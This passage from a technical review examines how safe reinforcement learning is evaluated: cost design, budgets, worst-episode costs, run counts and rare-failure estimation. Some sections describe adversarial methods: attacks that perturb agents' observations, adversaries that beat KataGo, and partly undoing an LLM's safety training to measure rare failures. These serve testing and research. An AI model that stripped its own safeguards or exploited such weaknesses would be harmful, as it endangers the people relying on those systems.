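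In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that a summed cost treats a few severe events like many mild ones. They propose a measure for use during training that is based on the longest unbroken run of costly steps in an episode. Twenty scattered steps of contact would score 1 and twenty consecutive steps would score 20, although both have a total cost of 20. This would distinguish a robot that pins someone to a wall from one that brushes past people. The measure still uses duration as a proxy for severity, so a brief, violent collision would score as low as a graze.

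Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a cumulative budget suits fuel or total exposure but does not suit many other violations. In their simulations of a walking human body, for example, excessive force on a joint is a sign that the gait is deteriorating. They therefore replace the budget with a rule under which each violation reduces the value of the current reward and all later reward, as if the walker might not have survived it.

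The cost score omits some harms. In Goal1, the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, hitting the vase adds no cost, and the same is true of the pillar in Push1. A robot could smash the vase in every episode and still get a perfect safety score. Messick calls this kind of gap construct underrepresentation. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks do not cover every type of constraint, and that they have not fully included the safety of people who work alongside AI, which is the main concern for the warehouse robot.

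Ray and colleagues respond to a more general form of this criticism, which is that a badly designed cost function is as dangerous as a badly designed reward, so constraints merely move the problem. Their answer is that researchers can learn cost functions from human judgments, as they already do with rewards. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, present a method for doing so. An annotator compares two episodes, says which is safer, and also labels each as safe or unsafe. A neural network then learns a cost function that agrees with those answers. The standard model for such comparisons is

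P(episode 1 is judged safer) = 1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂))

where Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂ are the learned costs of the two episodes.

This model is good at ranking episodes, but a constraint on average cost also depends on how much worse the bad episodes are. Li and colleagues found that the standard model underestimates the few very costly ones, so a learned cost can match most individual judgments and still be wrong about the average. On the Button task, the standard model was 82% accurate, yet the policy trained on it had a true average cost of 51 against a budget of 40. Their own method pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes further above the limit. It was 80% accurate, and its policy averaged 38.

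For the robot and driving tasks, however, a program rather than a person made these judgments, using the simulator's own cost and budget. This is a reasonable way to test whether the method can recover a known cost function, but it provides no evidence that the cost function captures harm. If the simulator assigns no cost to hitting a vase, the program will also label it harmless.

### Where the budget comes from

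Safety Gym supplies the costs, but Ray and colleagues leave the budget to the system's human designer. They chose a budget of 25 for their own experiments. They list it among the training settings, alongside the sizes of the neural networks, and give no reason for it.

They do explain what a budget should mean. They think a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer, and that the budget marks that point. This would justify a budget of 25 well if someone had shown that a robot is safe enough when it spends 2.5% of its time in hazards. Even without such evidence, the choice of 25 strongly affects how agents compare. Under one of their rules, any agent that exceeds the budget is strictly worse than any agent that meets it, so an agent with an average cost of 24 beats one with 26, no matter how much more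 work the second agent does.

Ji and colleagues used the limit of 25 for all their algorithms and tasks, and Tomilin and colleagues use the same limit in CRAX. This limit is much stricter for some tasks than for others. When Ji and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, the average cost was 48 for the Point robot on Goal1 (PointGoal1) and 933 for HalfCheetah. Meeting the limit therefore means cutting violations by about half in PointGoal1 and by 97% in HalfCheetah.

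Li and colleagues instead give each task its own budget, from 5 to 40, because a uniform budget is often uninformative. A loose limit makes an easy task trivial, and a tight one makes a hard task infeasible. To confirm this, they repeated the experiments with a budget of 20 for every task. The table shows the results for PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO and had access to the true cost in these experiments.

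| Task | Task-specific budget | Return with that budget | Return with a budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Push | 35 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Button | 40 | 9.0 | 2.6 |

Quadrupling the running robots' budget barely changed their returns. On Push and Button, the lower budget reduced the return by 62% and 71%, respectively. The other methods' returns also collapsed on those tasks, and Li and colleagues conclude that the uniform budget made the methods impossible to tell apart.

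This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, because a budget that none of them could meet would not help rank them. But the budgets then reflect how hard the tasks are, not how much harm is tolerable. The Button robot is allowed eight times as many steps in violation as HalfCheetah because its task is harder. A warehouse owner could not justify twice as many collisions with packers by pointing out that the aisles are narrow.

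Meeting an arbitrary cost limit does show that the method can hold cost near a number someone else chooses. If safety experts later determine a tolerable level, an engineer could use it as the limit. Results at several limits are better evidence of this than results at one. In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained their method on PointGoal1 with limits of 10, 25 and 40. Average cost settled below the two higher limits but fluctuated around the limit of 10, with slight violations.

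### Costs in the worst episodes

Even with a sound cost and a well-chosen budget, an average can hide very bad episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how bad these episodes are for five standard algorithms. They used each algorithm to train policies on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, all with a budget of 25. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each combine a Lagrange multiplier with a different training procedure. CPO (constrained policy optimization) tries to keep each policy update within the budget, and FOCOPS solves a similar problem with simpler calculations.

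After training, they ran each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the ten highest episode costs to get the CVaR for the worst 10%. They call a policy "tail-safe" if this figure is at most 25. Each result in the table is an average over the training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-10% cost | Worst-10% cost ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
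| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
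| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

The worst-10% cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, so none of the results was tail-safe. Eight of the nine also failed the ordinary test, because their mean cost was above 25. Only CPO on PointGoal1, with a mean of 19, would have passed in a typical paper. Its ten worst episodes averaged 139 and made up 73% of its total cost, while the other 90 averaged less than 6. Its return was only 2.9, against about 25 for three of the other algorithms, so it stayed within the budget on average while doing little of its task.

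The same pattern appeared on PointPush1, a box-pushing task. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8, a worst-10% cost of 76 and a return of about zero.

Tetteh and Fleming then tested whether stricter constraints would fix the problem. They tried four approaches:

- **Feasibility gating:** the agent learns to predict whether a violation is coming. It pursues reward where it expects none and concentrates on avoiding violations elsewhere.
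- **Budget as state:** the agent observes how much of its budget remains, as in the equivalence that Wachi and colleagues prove, and receives a penalty instead of reward once it has overspent.
- **Tail-driven multiplier:** the Lagrange multiplier responds to the worst recent episodes instead of the average. One version uses the worst 10% of the last ten episodes, which is a single episode.
- **Tail prediction for each situation:** the agent estimates the whole range of future costs for each possible action, and training penalizes actions according to the upper end of that range.

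All four approaches failed in the same way. As the cost penalties increased, return on PointGoal1 fell toward zero, but the worst-10% cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where the study tested two of the approaches, the worst-10% cost stayed between 200 and 420. The study suggests that hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task, but its experiments don't isolate the cause. Each of the 38 training runs in this part of the study used a different configuration or task, so none of the failures has a repeat run.

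The running robots did much better. OQ-SAC, which also penalizes the upper end of the predicted costs and explores optimistically during training, was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the fifth had a worst-10% cost of 28. On HalfCheetah, its worst-10% cost was zero, compared with 597 for SAC-Lagrangian, and it kept 88% of SAC-Lagrangian's return. SAC-Lagrangian was also tail-safe on Ant and Walker2d. Training with an internal budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25 also produced some tail-safe policies on HalfCheetah and Hopper, though each setting had only one run.

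According to Tetteh and Fleming, the tail was controllable only where policies could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and high in return. A running robot can do this by running a little slower. On the navigation task PointButton1, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes were within budget. But every success was on a running task and every failure on a navigation task, so other differences between the tasks could explain the result.

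The figures also may not show the algorithms at their best. Most results come from three training runs, and each worst-10% figure comes from only ten episodes per run. Training lasted a million steps, while Ray and colleagues trained their Point robots for ten million. For CPO on PointGoal1, Ji and colleagues report a return of 20.5 and a mean cost of 27, while Tetteh and Fleming report 2.9 and 19. For PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, Ji and colleagues report a mean cost of 0, and Tetteh and Fleming report 548. Longer training or better tuning might therefore lower some of the worst-10% costs. The study still shows that mean cost is a poor guide to the worst episodes, because that conclusion requires only that some policies have worst episodes far costlier than their mean suggests.

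Chemingui and colleagues' results are more encouraging. In the last fifth of ten million training steps on PointGoal1, their method kept 98.7% of episodes within a cost limit of 25, with an average return of 9.8 in those episodes. CPO kept only 26% within the limit, with a return of 19.2. However, these figures don't show how far the other episodes exceeded the limit, and the method is designed to ignore this, clipping costs so that every episode over the limit counts the same. If the remaining 1.3% of episodes had an average cost of 50, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes would be at most about 28. If they averaged 500, it would be at least 65.

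Even when a high share of episodes are safe, the rest can far exceed the cost budget. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's runs, on a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94 of 100 episodes were within budget, but the worst 10% had an average cost of 116. The six episodes over budget must have averaged at least 177.

### Checks a researcher can run

Researchers can test the scoring inference before training by listing the hazards first and then choosing the cost. For the warehouse robot, the list might include hitting a person, dropping a parcel on someone, blocking a fire exit, and startling a worker into the path of a forklift. A cost for contact covers only the first, so the researchers should either add costs for the others or limit their claim to contact. If they start with a convenient cost instead, they can easily end up thinking only of the hazards it covers.

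The researchers can then stage each hazard in the simulator at several severities. If the cost score is the same at all of them, the researchers can report that it does not measure severity.

After training, researchers can score the same episodes with an independent measure of harm. Kwon and colleagues did this when they judged insulin policies by clinical measures instead of the training cost. For a robot, the measure could be peak contact force, which a physics simulator can calculate, or ratings from people who watch recordings without knowing the cost. The sample should include plenty of episodes with zero cost, because the cost missed any harm that occurred in them. If raters judge 6 of 50 such episodes dangerous, the researchers can identify what happened in those six and add it to the cost. Labels generated from the cost itself, like those in Li and colleagues' robot experiments,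 cannot serve this purpose. Safety Gym's hazard circles have no physical measure of harm until someone decides what the circles represent.

Watching the ten episodes with the highest cost from each training run takes little time and can show what caused the high totals. Tetteh and Fleming plotted how cost accumulated during 40 episodes of one policy per task, and in the worst navigation episodes it built up over much of the episode. That pattern could come from a robot stuck on the edge of one hazard or from a robot that drives through a new hazard on the way to every goal. In a real building, these would be different dangers and would need different remedies. A recording may also reveal a fault in the simulator, such as a robot wedged inside a pillar.

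Tetteh and Fleming recommend reporting the worst-10% cost together with how often safe episodes occur and how much return they earn. Safety Gym also outputs a separate cost for each kind of object, so a paper can show whether its total comes from hazards, vases or gremlins. The best option is to publish the return and itemized cost of every test episode, which takes only 100 rows per training run in a study like Tetteh and Fleming's. Readers who think that 25 is the wrong budget, or that a gremlin matters more than a vase, can then recalculate the results.

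## Estimating how often training yields unsafe behavior

Even a complete list of test episodes covers only the episodes that were run. The sampling inference extends the result to further episodes of the same policy and to further training runs of the same method.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose that researchers test one policy for the warehouse robot and see no serious collision. Let p be the true probability of a serious collision in an episode. If the episodes are independent, the probability that n of them in a row are free of collisions is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

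(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 clean episodes, the bound is 2.95%, so the policy could hit someone hard in one shift out of 34. After n clean episodes, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. Getting the bound below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean episodes, or about 4,740 episodes if one of them contains a collision. The researchers have to choose the number of episodes before testing, because someone who keeps testing until the record looks good enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

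*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how much testing it can take to show that failures are rare. Suppose a car company judges that one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be 95% confident that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a crash.

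The same formula applies to training runs, with p as the share of runs that yield an unsafe policy.

| Training runs, all of them safe | Share of unsafe runs that is still possible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A typical result in Tetteh and Fleming's study is based on three policies. Even if all three had been safe, the method could still produce unsafe policies more than half the time.

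A claim about a method usually covers both training runs and episodes. Suppose researchers want to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of training runs yield an unsafe policy, meaning one that fails in more than 1 in 1,000 episodes. They test each policy for 2,995 episodes and pass it if it never fails. An unsafe policy has at most a 5% chance of passing, so if a share q of runs is unsafe, a random run passes with probability at most 1 − 0.95q. The chance that n independent runs all pass is then at most (1 − 0.95q)^n. With q = 0.05, this falls below 5% at n = 62, so the researchers need 62 training runs and 185,690 episodes in total, all without a failure.

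These bounds use only whether each run was safe, not how far its cost was below the limit, so they may be too pessimistic if costs vary smoothly around a typical value. For example, if five policies have average costs of 3, 4, 3, 5 and 4 against a limit of 25, a sixth with a cost of 30 looks unlikely. This reasoning doesn't hold if training occasionally goes wrong in a completely different way, because we can't tell from five good runs how bad a failed one would be.

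### Five training runs are not 500 tests

Training does seem to go wrong in that way. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) propose a technique that steers a policy toward lower-cost actions during training. They trained five policies with each method and tested every policy for 100 episodes. On the HalfCheetah running task, the SAC-Lagrangian policies had a mean cost of 195.3 over the 500 episodes, with a standard deviation of 389.3, against a limit of 25.

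A single failed run would explain these figures almost exactly. If four policies had a cost of 0 in every episode and the fifth had a cost of 976 out of a possible 1,000, the mean would be 195 and the standard deviation 390. The returns, 3,322 ± 3,430, would also fit if the fifth policy ignored the speed limit and had a return of about 10,200, while the other four had returns of about 1,600.

If the 500 episodes were independent tests of the method, the standard error of the mean cost would be 389/√500, or about 17. But in this reconstruction there are only five separate observations, four zeros and one 976, and the standard error of their mean is 195. In general, with k training runs and m episodes from each,

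variance of the mean = σ²_run / k + σ²_episode / (km)

where σ²_run is the variance between policies and σ²_episode the variance between episodes of one policy. Running more episodes reduces only the second term. If ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between policies, the km episodes are worth km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With five runs of 100 episodes, that is 500 if ρ = 0, 46 if ρ = 0.1, and 5 if ρ = 1.

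With the new technique, SAC had a cost of 0.0 ± 0.0 on the same task. This result would put the failure rate below 0.6% if it counted as 500 independent tests, but counted as five training runs, it is consistent with up to 45% of runs being unsafe. It is also weak evidence that the technique prevents failed runs. If both versions were equally likely to fail and one of the ten runs failed, there would be a 50% chance that the failed run used the ordinary version.

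The comparison across tasks is more convincing because SAC had a lower average cost with the technique than without it on all eight tasks. If the two versions were equally good, that would happen by chance only once in 256 times. This is evidence that the technique lowers average cost on tasks of this kind. It doesn't show how often the technique yields an unsafe policy, and five runs per task are too few to estimate that.

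Reinforcement learning researchers have known about this problem for years. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained the same algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and found a statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how to choose the number of runs using statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects a real difference. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is

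runs per method ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, gives 16 runs per method for a gain of 5 percentage points and 99 for a gain of 2. Both figures match this formula if σ is 5 percentage points.

No single number of runs is always enough. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed, for example when one run in five fails badly. According to *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking, it is hard to predict how many runs are needed to identify the best algorithm, and testing in more environments reduces uncertainty about overall performance.

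### Eight methods on CRAX

Researchers usually justify using few training runs by saying that each one takes too long. Tomilin and colleagues designed CRAX to make training faster by simulating thousands of copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor. They compared seven safe reinforcement learning methods, plus ordinary PPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs of 500 million steps for each combination. They finished in two weeks on one graphics processor and estimate that the same experiments would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

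In three of the tasks, a robot reaches goals, pushes a block or moves in a circle while avoiding hazards. In another four, a robot has to run below a speed limit, crouch under a low ceiling, step around danger zones, or walk with some of its legs raised. In the last task, a robot arm reaches for a target.

A method wins a task if it has the highest return among the safe methods, again meaning those with an average cost below 25.

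| Method | How it treats cost | Wins at levels 1, 2, 3 | Safe tasks at levels 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 1, 1, 0 | 25%, 12%, 0% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 0, 0, 1 | 88%, 38%, 25% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Uses a Lagrange multiplier | 2, 0, 0 | 88%, 100%, 100% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the multiplier like an industrial controller | 0, 0, 1 | 100%, 50%, 88% |
| PPOSauté | Lets the agent observe its remaining budget | 1, 0, 0 | 38%, 25%, 12% |
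| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is over budget | 2, 3, 3 | 62%, 75%, 75% |
| FOCOPS | Keeps each policy update small and within the budget | 1, 2, 3 | 75%, 88%, 88% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 1, 2, 0 | 75%, 62%, 38% |

No method is best on every task. P3O has the most wins, with eight, followed by FOCOPS with six. PPO-Lagrangian is safe on the most tasks, but its return is often low and was zero on the hardest version of the leg-raising task. Ordinary PPO has two wins, which is more than three of the methods designed for safety have, because on some tasks the cost limit of 25 is so loose that even a policy trained without regard to cost stays under it.

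A safety figure of 88% means that the average cost of ten policies was below 25 on seven of the eight tasks, not that 88% of training runs or episodes were safe. The difference matters because several methods push cost toward the limit. On the easiest goal task, five methods had average costs between 24.8 and 25.2. If ten policies average 24.9, several of them may well be above 25. The safe label also depends on tiny differences. On this task, FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 but counted as unsafe with a cost of 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian ranked first with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9.

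To find out how many training runs a comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on the eight easiest tasks. They measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval around each average, as a percentage of that average. Across tasks, the half-width fell from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five, then decreased only slowly. With ten runs, it was around 5% on two of the navigation tasks but still about 30% on three harder tasks, where training occasionally produced no useful policy.

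Using only a few runs can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. On the block-pushing and robot arm tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree, which a reader could not have known from those three alone.

Estimating how often training yields an unsafe policy takes more runs than estimating an average. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that runs beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, which is reasonable advice for averages. But going from five clean runs to 20 cuts the upper bound on the share of unsafe runs from 45% to 14%. The extra runs are now practical on a fast simulator. A full PPO run on the robot arm task took 13 minutes, so 59 runs would take about 13 hours.

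### One setting can reverse a ranking

Training also depends on settings that researchers choose, such as the learning rate and the size of the networks. Most methods in CRAX share a PPO setting called the clip, which limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. A clip of 0.3 removes the incentive to change that probability by more than 30%. Tomilin and colleagues took this value from software tuned for robots with no safety constraint and used it for their main results. They then varied the clip on the easiest block-pushing task, with three shorter training runs per value.

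| Method | Return with clip 0.3 | Return with clip 0.1 | Cost with clip 0.3 | Cost with clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.3 | 25.9 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 (no clip) | – | 24.2 (no clip) | – |

FOCOPS gets twice the return of PPO-Lagrangian when PPO-Lagrangian uses a clip of 0.3, but with a clip of 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's return is 60% higher than FOCOPS's at about the same cost. Changing one of FOCOPS's own settings raised its return to 71.2 in longer runs, which is still lower than PPO-Lagrangian's with a clip of 0.1. FOCOPS's win on this task therefore reflects the default settings as much as the methods.

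Cost was less sensitive than return for most methods, which makes claims about constraint satisfaction easier to support. PPOSauté was an exception because its cost depended heavily on a setting that discounts how much of the budget the agent has used. With this setting at 0.95, its average costs on three tasks were between 84 and 102. At 0.999, they were between 0.2 and 11.4, but its return was negative on two of the three tasks. A claim that PPOSauté is safe therefore has to specify the value of this setting.

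Tuning can also hide unsafe runs. Suppose that half of a method's training runs are unsafe whatever the settings. Three runs with the same settings will all be safe one time in eight. A researcher who tries ten combinations of settings, with three runs each, has a 74% chance of finding at least one whose runs are all safe. Reporting only that combination will make the method look reliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* criticizes a similar practice, reporting only the best few of several runs.

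Researchers can fix this by choosing the settings first, then training again from new random starting points and counting only the new runs. They should also report how many combinations of settings they tried. A customer who needs to retune the robot for her own warehouse will repeat the whole search, so for her the tuning procedure is part of the method.

### Unsafe events during training

Tomilin and colleagues also measure how far cost exceeds the budget during training, using

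(1 / (dT)) ∫₀ᵀ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

where d is the budget, T is the length of training, and C(t) is the average episode cost at time t. A value of 0.5 means that cost exceeded the budget by half the budget, averaged over all of training. For a warehouse robot with a budget of 10 that trains for 10,000 shifts, this would be 50,000 time steps of contact beyond what the budget allowed.

Of the four methods measured this way, P3O had the highest violation on seven of the eight easiest tasks. On the task where a humanoid robot must obey a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the budget itself. Three of the four methods exceeded the budget while learning this task, although all four met it at the end. P3O learned fastest on average and had the most wins, so a reader who saw only the final results would choose the method that was most dangerous to train.

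Here too, predicting the violations in the next run requires several runs. The measure also averages over episodes, so it can miss a single disastrous event that the training log would record.

### Searching for rare failures

Most episodes in random testing involve situations that the policy handles easily. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet, and in the median case the finished policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, testers would have to run more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of observing a fall, more than it took to train the policy.

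They therefore trained a second neural network to predict, from the robot's starting pose, how likely a fall was. The finished policy fell too rarely to supply examples, so they used records of earlier versions from the same training run, which fell more often. To test the policy, they drew 10,000 starting poses at random, ran an episode from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the robot fell.

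The search took a median of 33 episodes. In a driving simulator, a similar search found a crash in 5 episodes, while random testing took 1,000. All the starting conditions came from the ordinary test distribution, so random testing would eventually have found these failures too. The approach assumes that early versions of a policy fail in roughly the same situations as the final one. If the final policy has a new weakness, the predictor may miss it.

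Another experiment compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so those results could not be used to choose between them. Their true failure rates differed, however, and tests guided by the predictor selected a policy more than three times as reliable as one chosen by random testing. The failure rate did not fall steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

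### From found failures to a failure rate

A search for dangerous situations finds far more failures than would occur in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. If P(x) is the ordinary probability of starting condition x and Q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ, where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

Here cᵢ is 1 if test episode i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate equals the true rate on average if Q gives nonzero probability to every condition in which the policy can fail.

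Suppose 1% of warehouse shifts begin with the robot at a blind corner, and the robot has a serious collision in 5% of those shifts and never in the others. The true rate is then 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 shifts. An ordinary test of 1,000 shifts would most likely have no collisions. If researchers instead start half of the 1,000 test shifts at the corner, they can expect 25 collisions. They weight each collision by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 to correct for the extra corner starts, so 25 collisions give an estimate of 25 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0005.

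Now suppose that one collision also occurs in the 500 shifts that started elsewhere. Its weight is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, which is 99 times the weight of a collision in the other 500 shifts, and it raises the estimate to about 0.0025. A rare failure in a situation that the test undersamples can outweigh all the other failures found, and if it does not occur during the test, the estimate will be too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the test finds many failures.

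Uesato and colleagues show that the most efficient test chooses each starting condition in proportion to P(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the probability of failure from x. They don't know f(x), so they use their second network's prediction of it. For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate less precise, but not wrong on average, as long as no prediction is zero.

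*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies these ideas to a more realistic system, a policy for the four-legged robot Go2 that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of about 10% requires roughly 100 observed failures, so the number of random tests needed rises quickly as failures become rarer. Random testing of this policy would need about 280,000 episodes to produce 100 failures. The paper instead uses importance sampling that gives every scenario some chance of selection, which guards against the worst form of under-coverage.

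According to *SCARCE* (2026), the number rises to about 10 million at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. *SCARCE* builds on subset simulation, an older technique that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one shift in ten includes a close approach to a person, one in ten of those becomes a near miss, and so on for five stages, the final probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Each stage is common enough to measure. The technique requires a graded measure of how close an episode came to failure. Such a measure is often hard to design by hand, so *SCARCE* learns one from data.

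Another option is to make failures more common on purpose, then calculate the original failure rate from the higher one. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) do this with language models in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They partly reverse the effect of safety training, measure the altered model's failure rate, and extrapolate to the original model. With about 1,000 labeled outputs, they estimated rates as low as 1 in 100,000. The extrapolation depends on the failure rate changing in a regular way between the altered model and the original.

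*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial autonomous trucking system with two search methods, and both found failures where random testing found none. One method needed more computing power than the other but found failures that were more varied and more likely to occur, which are more useful for estimating a failure rate.

### Small errors in what the agent observes

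A search can also vary what the agent observes. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) added small errors to the observations of simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots, as a faulty sensor might, without changing their true situation. One attack chose errors to maximize cost, and another chose errors to maximize reward.

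The second attack can be the more dangerous of the two, even though it sounds harmless. When breaking the rules earns more reward, errors that increase reward also make the agent more likely to break them, and an operator who sees the return rise has no reason to suspect a problem. The researchers also prove that, under such conditions, the best policy within a cost budget uses the entire budget on average, so it has no margin for errors.

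Some of the tested policies were trained with PPO-Lagrangian alone, and others were also trained against the cost-maximizing attack. Each result in the table is an average over five training runs, with 50 episodes per run.

| Task | Trained against attack | Return without attack | Cost without attack | Cost under cost-maximizing attack | Cost under reward-maximizing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
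| Car-Run | No | 561 | 0.2 | 184 | 184 |
| Car-Run | Yes | 506 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ant-Run | No | 703 | 1.3 | 66 | 121 |
| Ant-Run | Yes | 615 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | No | 447 | 1.3 | 39 | 89 |
| Car-Circle | Yes | 270 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 9.0 |

Without an attack, the ordinary policies look almost perfectly safe. Training with random errors did not protect the car on the Car-Run task, where its cost under attack was still 184. Training against the attack worked far better, but it reduced the return by 10% on Car-Run and 40% on Car-Circle.

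These results show that a near-zero cost in a clean simulator can depend on precise observations. They don't measure how often a real sensor would cause an accident, because real sensors rarely make the worst possible error at every step, and the attack chose its errors using the agent's own estimates of future reward and cost.

### Losing positions in superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a harder test, because the policies are far better than any human and have trained against an opponent throughout. KataGo, a leading Go program, learns mostly by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against a version that searched deeply enough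 to be superhuman.

The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to defend and loses. Human experts have learned to use the same strategy. KataGo's record in ordinary games didn't reveal this weakness because ordinary opponents rarely create such positions.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three attempts to repair the Go program KataGo. In one, KataGo's developer had added examples of the losing positions to its training. The repaired program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, which used 8% as much computing power as the defense, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation of its strategy.

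The researchers then alternated nine rounds of attack and defense. A newly trained adversary with less than 5% of the final defender's computing power still beat it in 81% of games, but in only 4% when the defender searched more deeply. Finally, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and it lost 78% of games to an adapted adversary.

Losing at Go harms nobody, and most warehouse robots don't face an opponent who studies their weaknesses. For random hazards, the failure rate under ordinary conditions is still the relevant figure. But if someone might gain from making a system fail, that rate doesn't predict how often it will fail, because an attacker can repeat one rare failure at will. The Go results also show that a repair should be tested with a new attack on the repaired program. Defending against a known attack was easy every time, so passing the old test was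 only weak evidence that the weakness was gone.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search for unsafe behavior is not strong evidence of safety, because the search may have been poor. Uesato and colleagues also tried restarting the humanoid from every pose that had led to a fall during training. For one policy this produced no falls, although the policy could still fall from other poses. In the Go experiments, three of the adversaries trained in the middle rounds did badly against their opponents, which made those versions of KataGo look robust, but the final adversary beat all of those versions.

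The formula for clean records does not apply to such a search, because it assumes that the test episodes are a random sample of ordinary conditions. If the search chose conditions at random with known probabilities Q(x), a weaker version does apply. Let w_max be the largest weight P(x)/Q(x) of any starting condition. The failure rate in the test is then at least p/w_max, so n tests without failure give

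p ≤ w_max × (1 − 0.05^(1/n))

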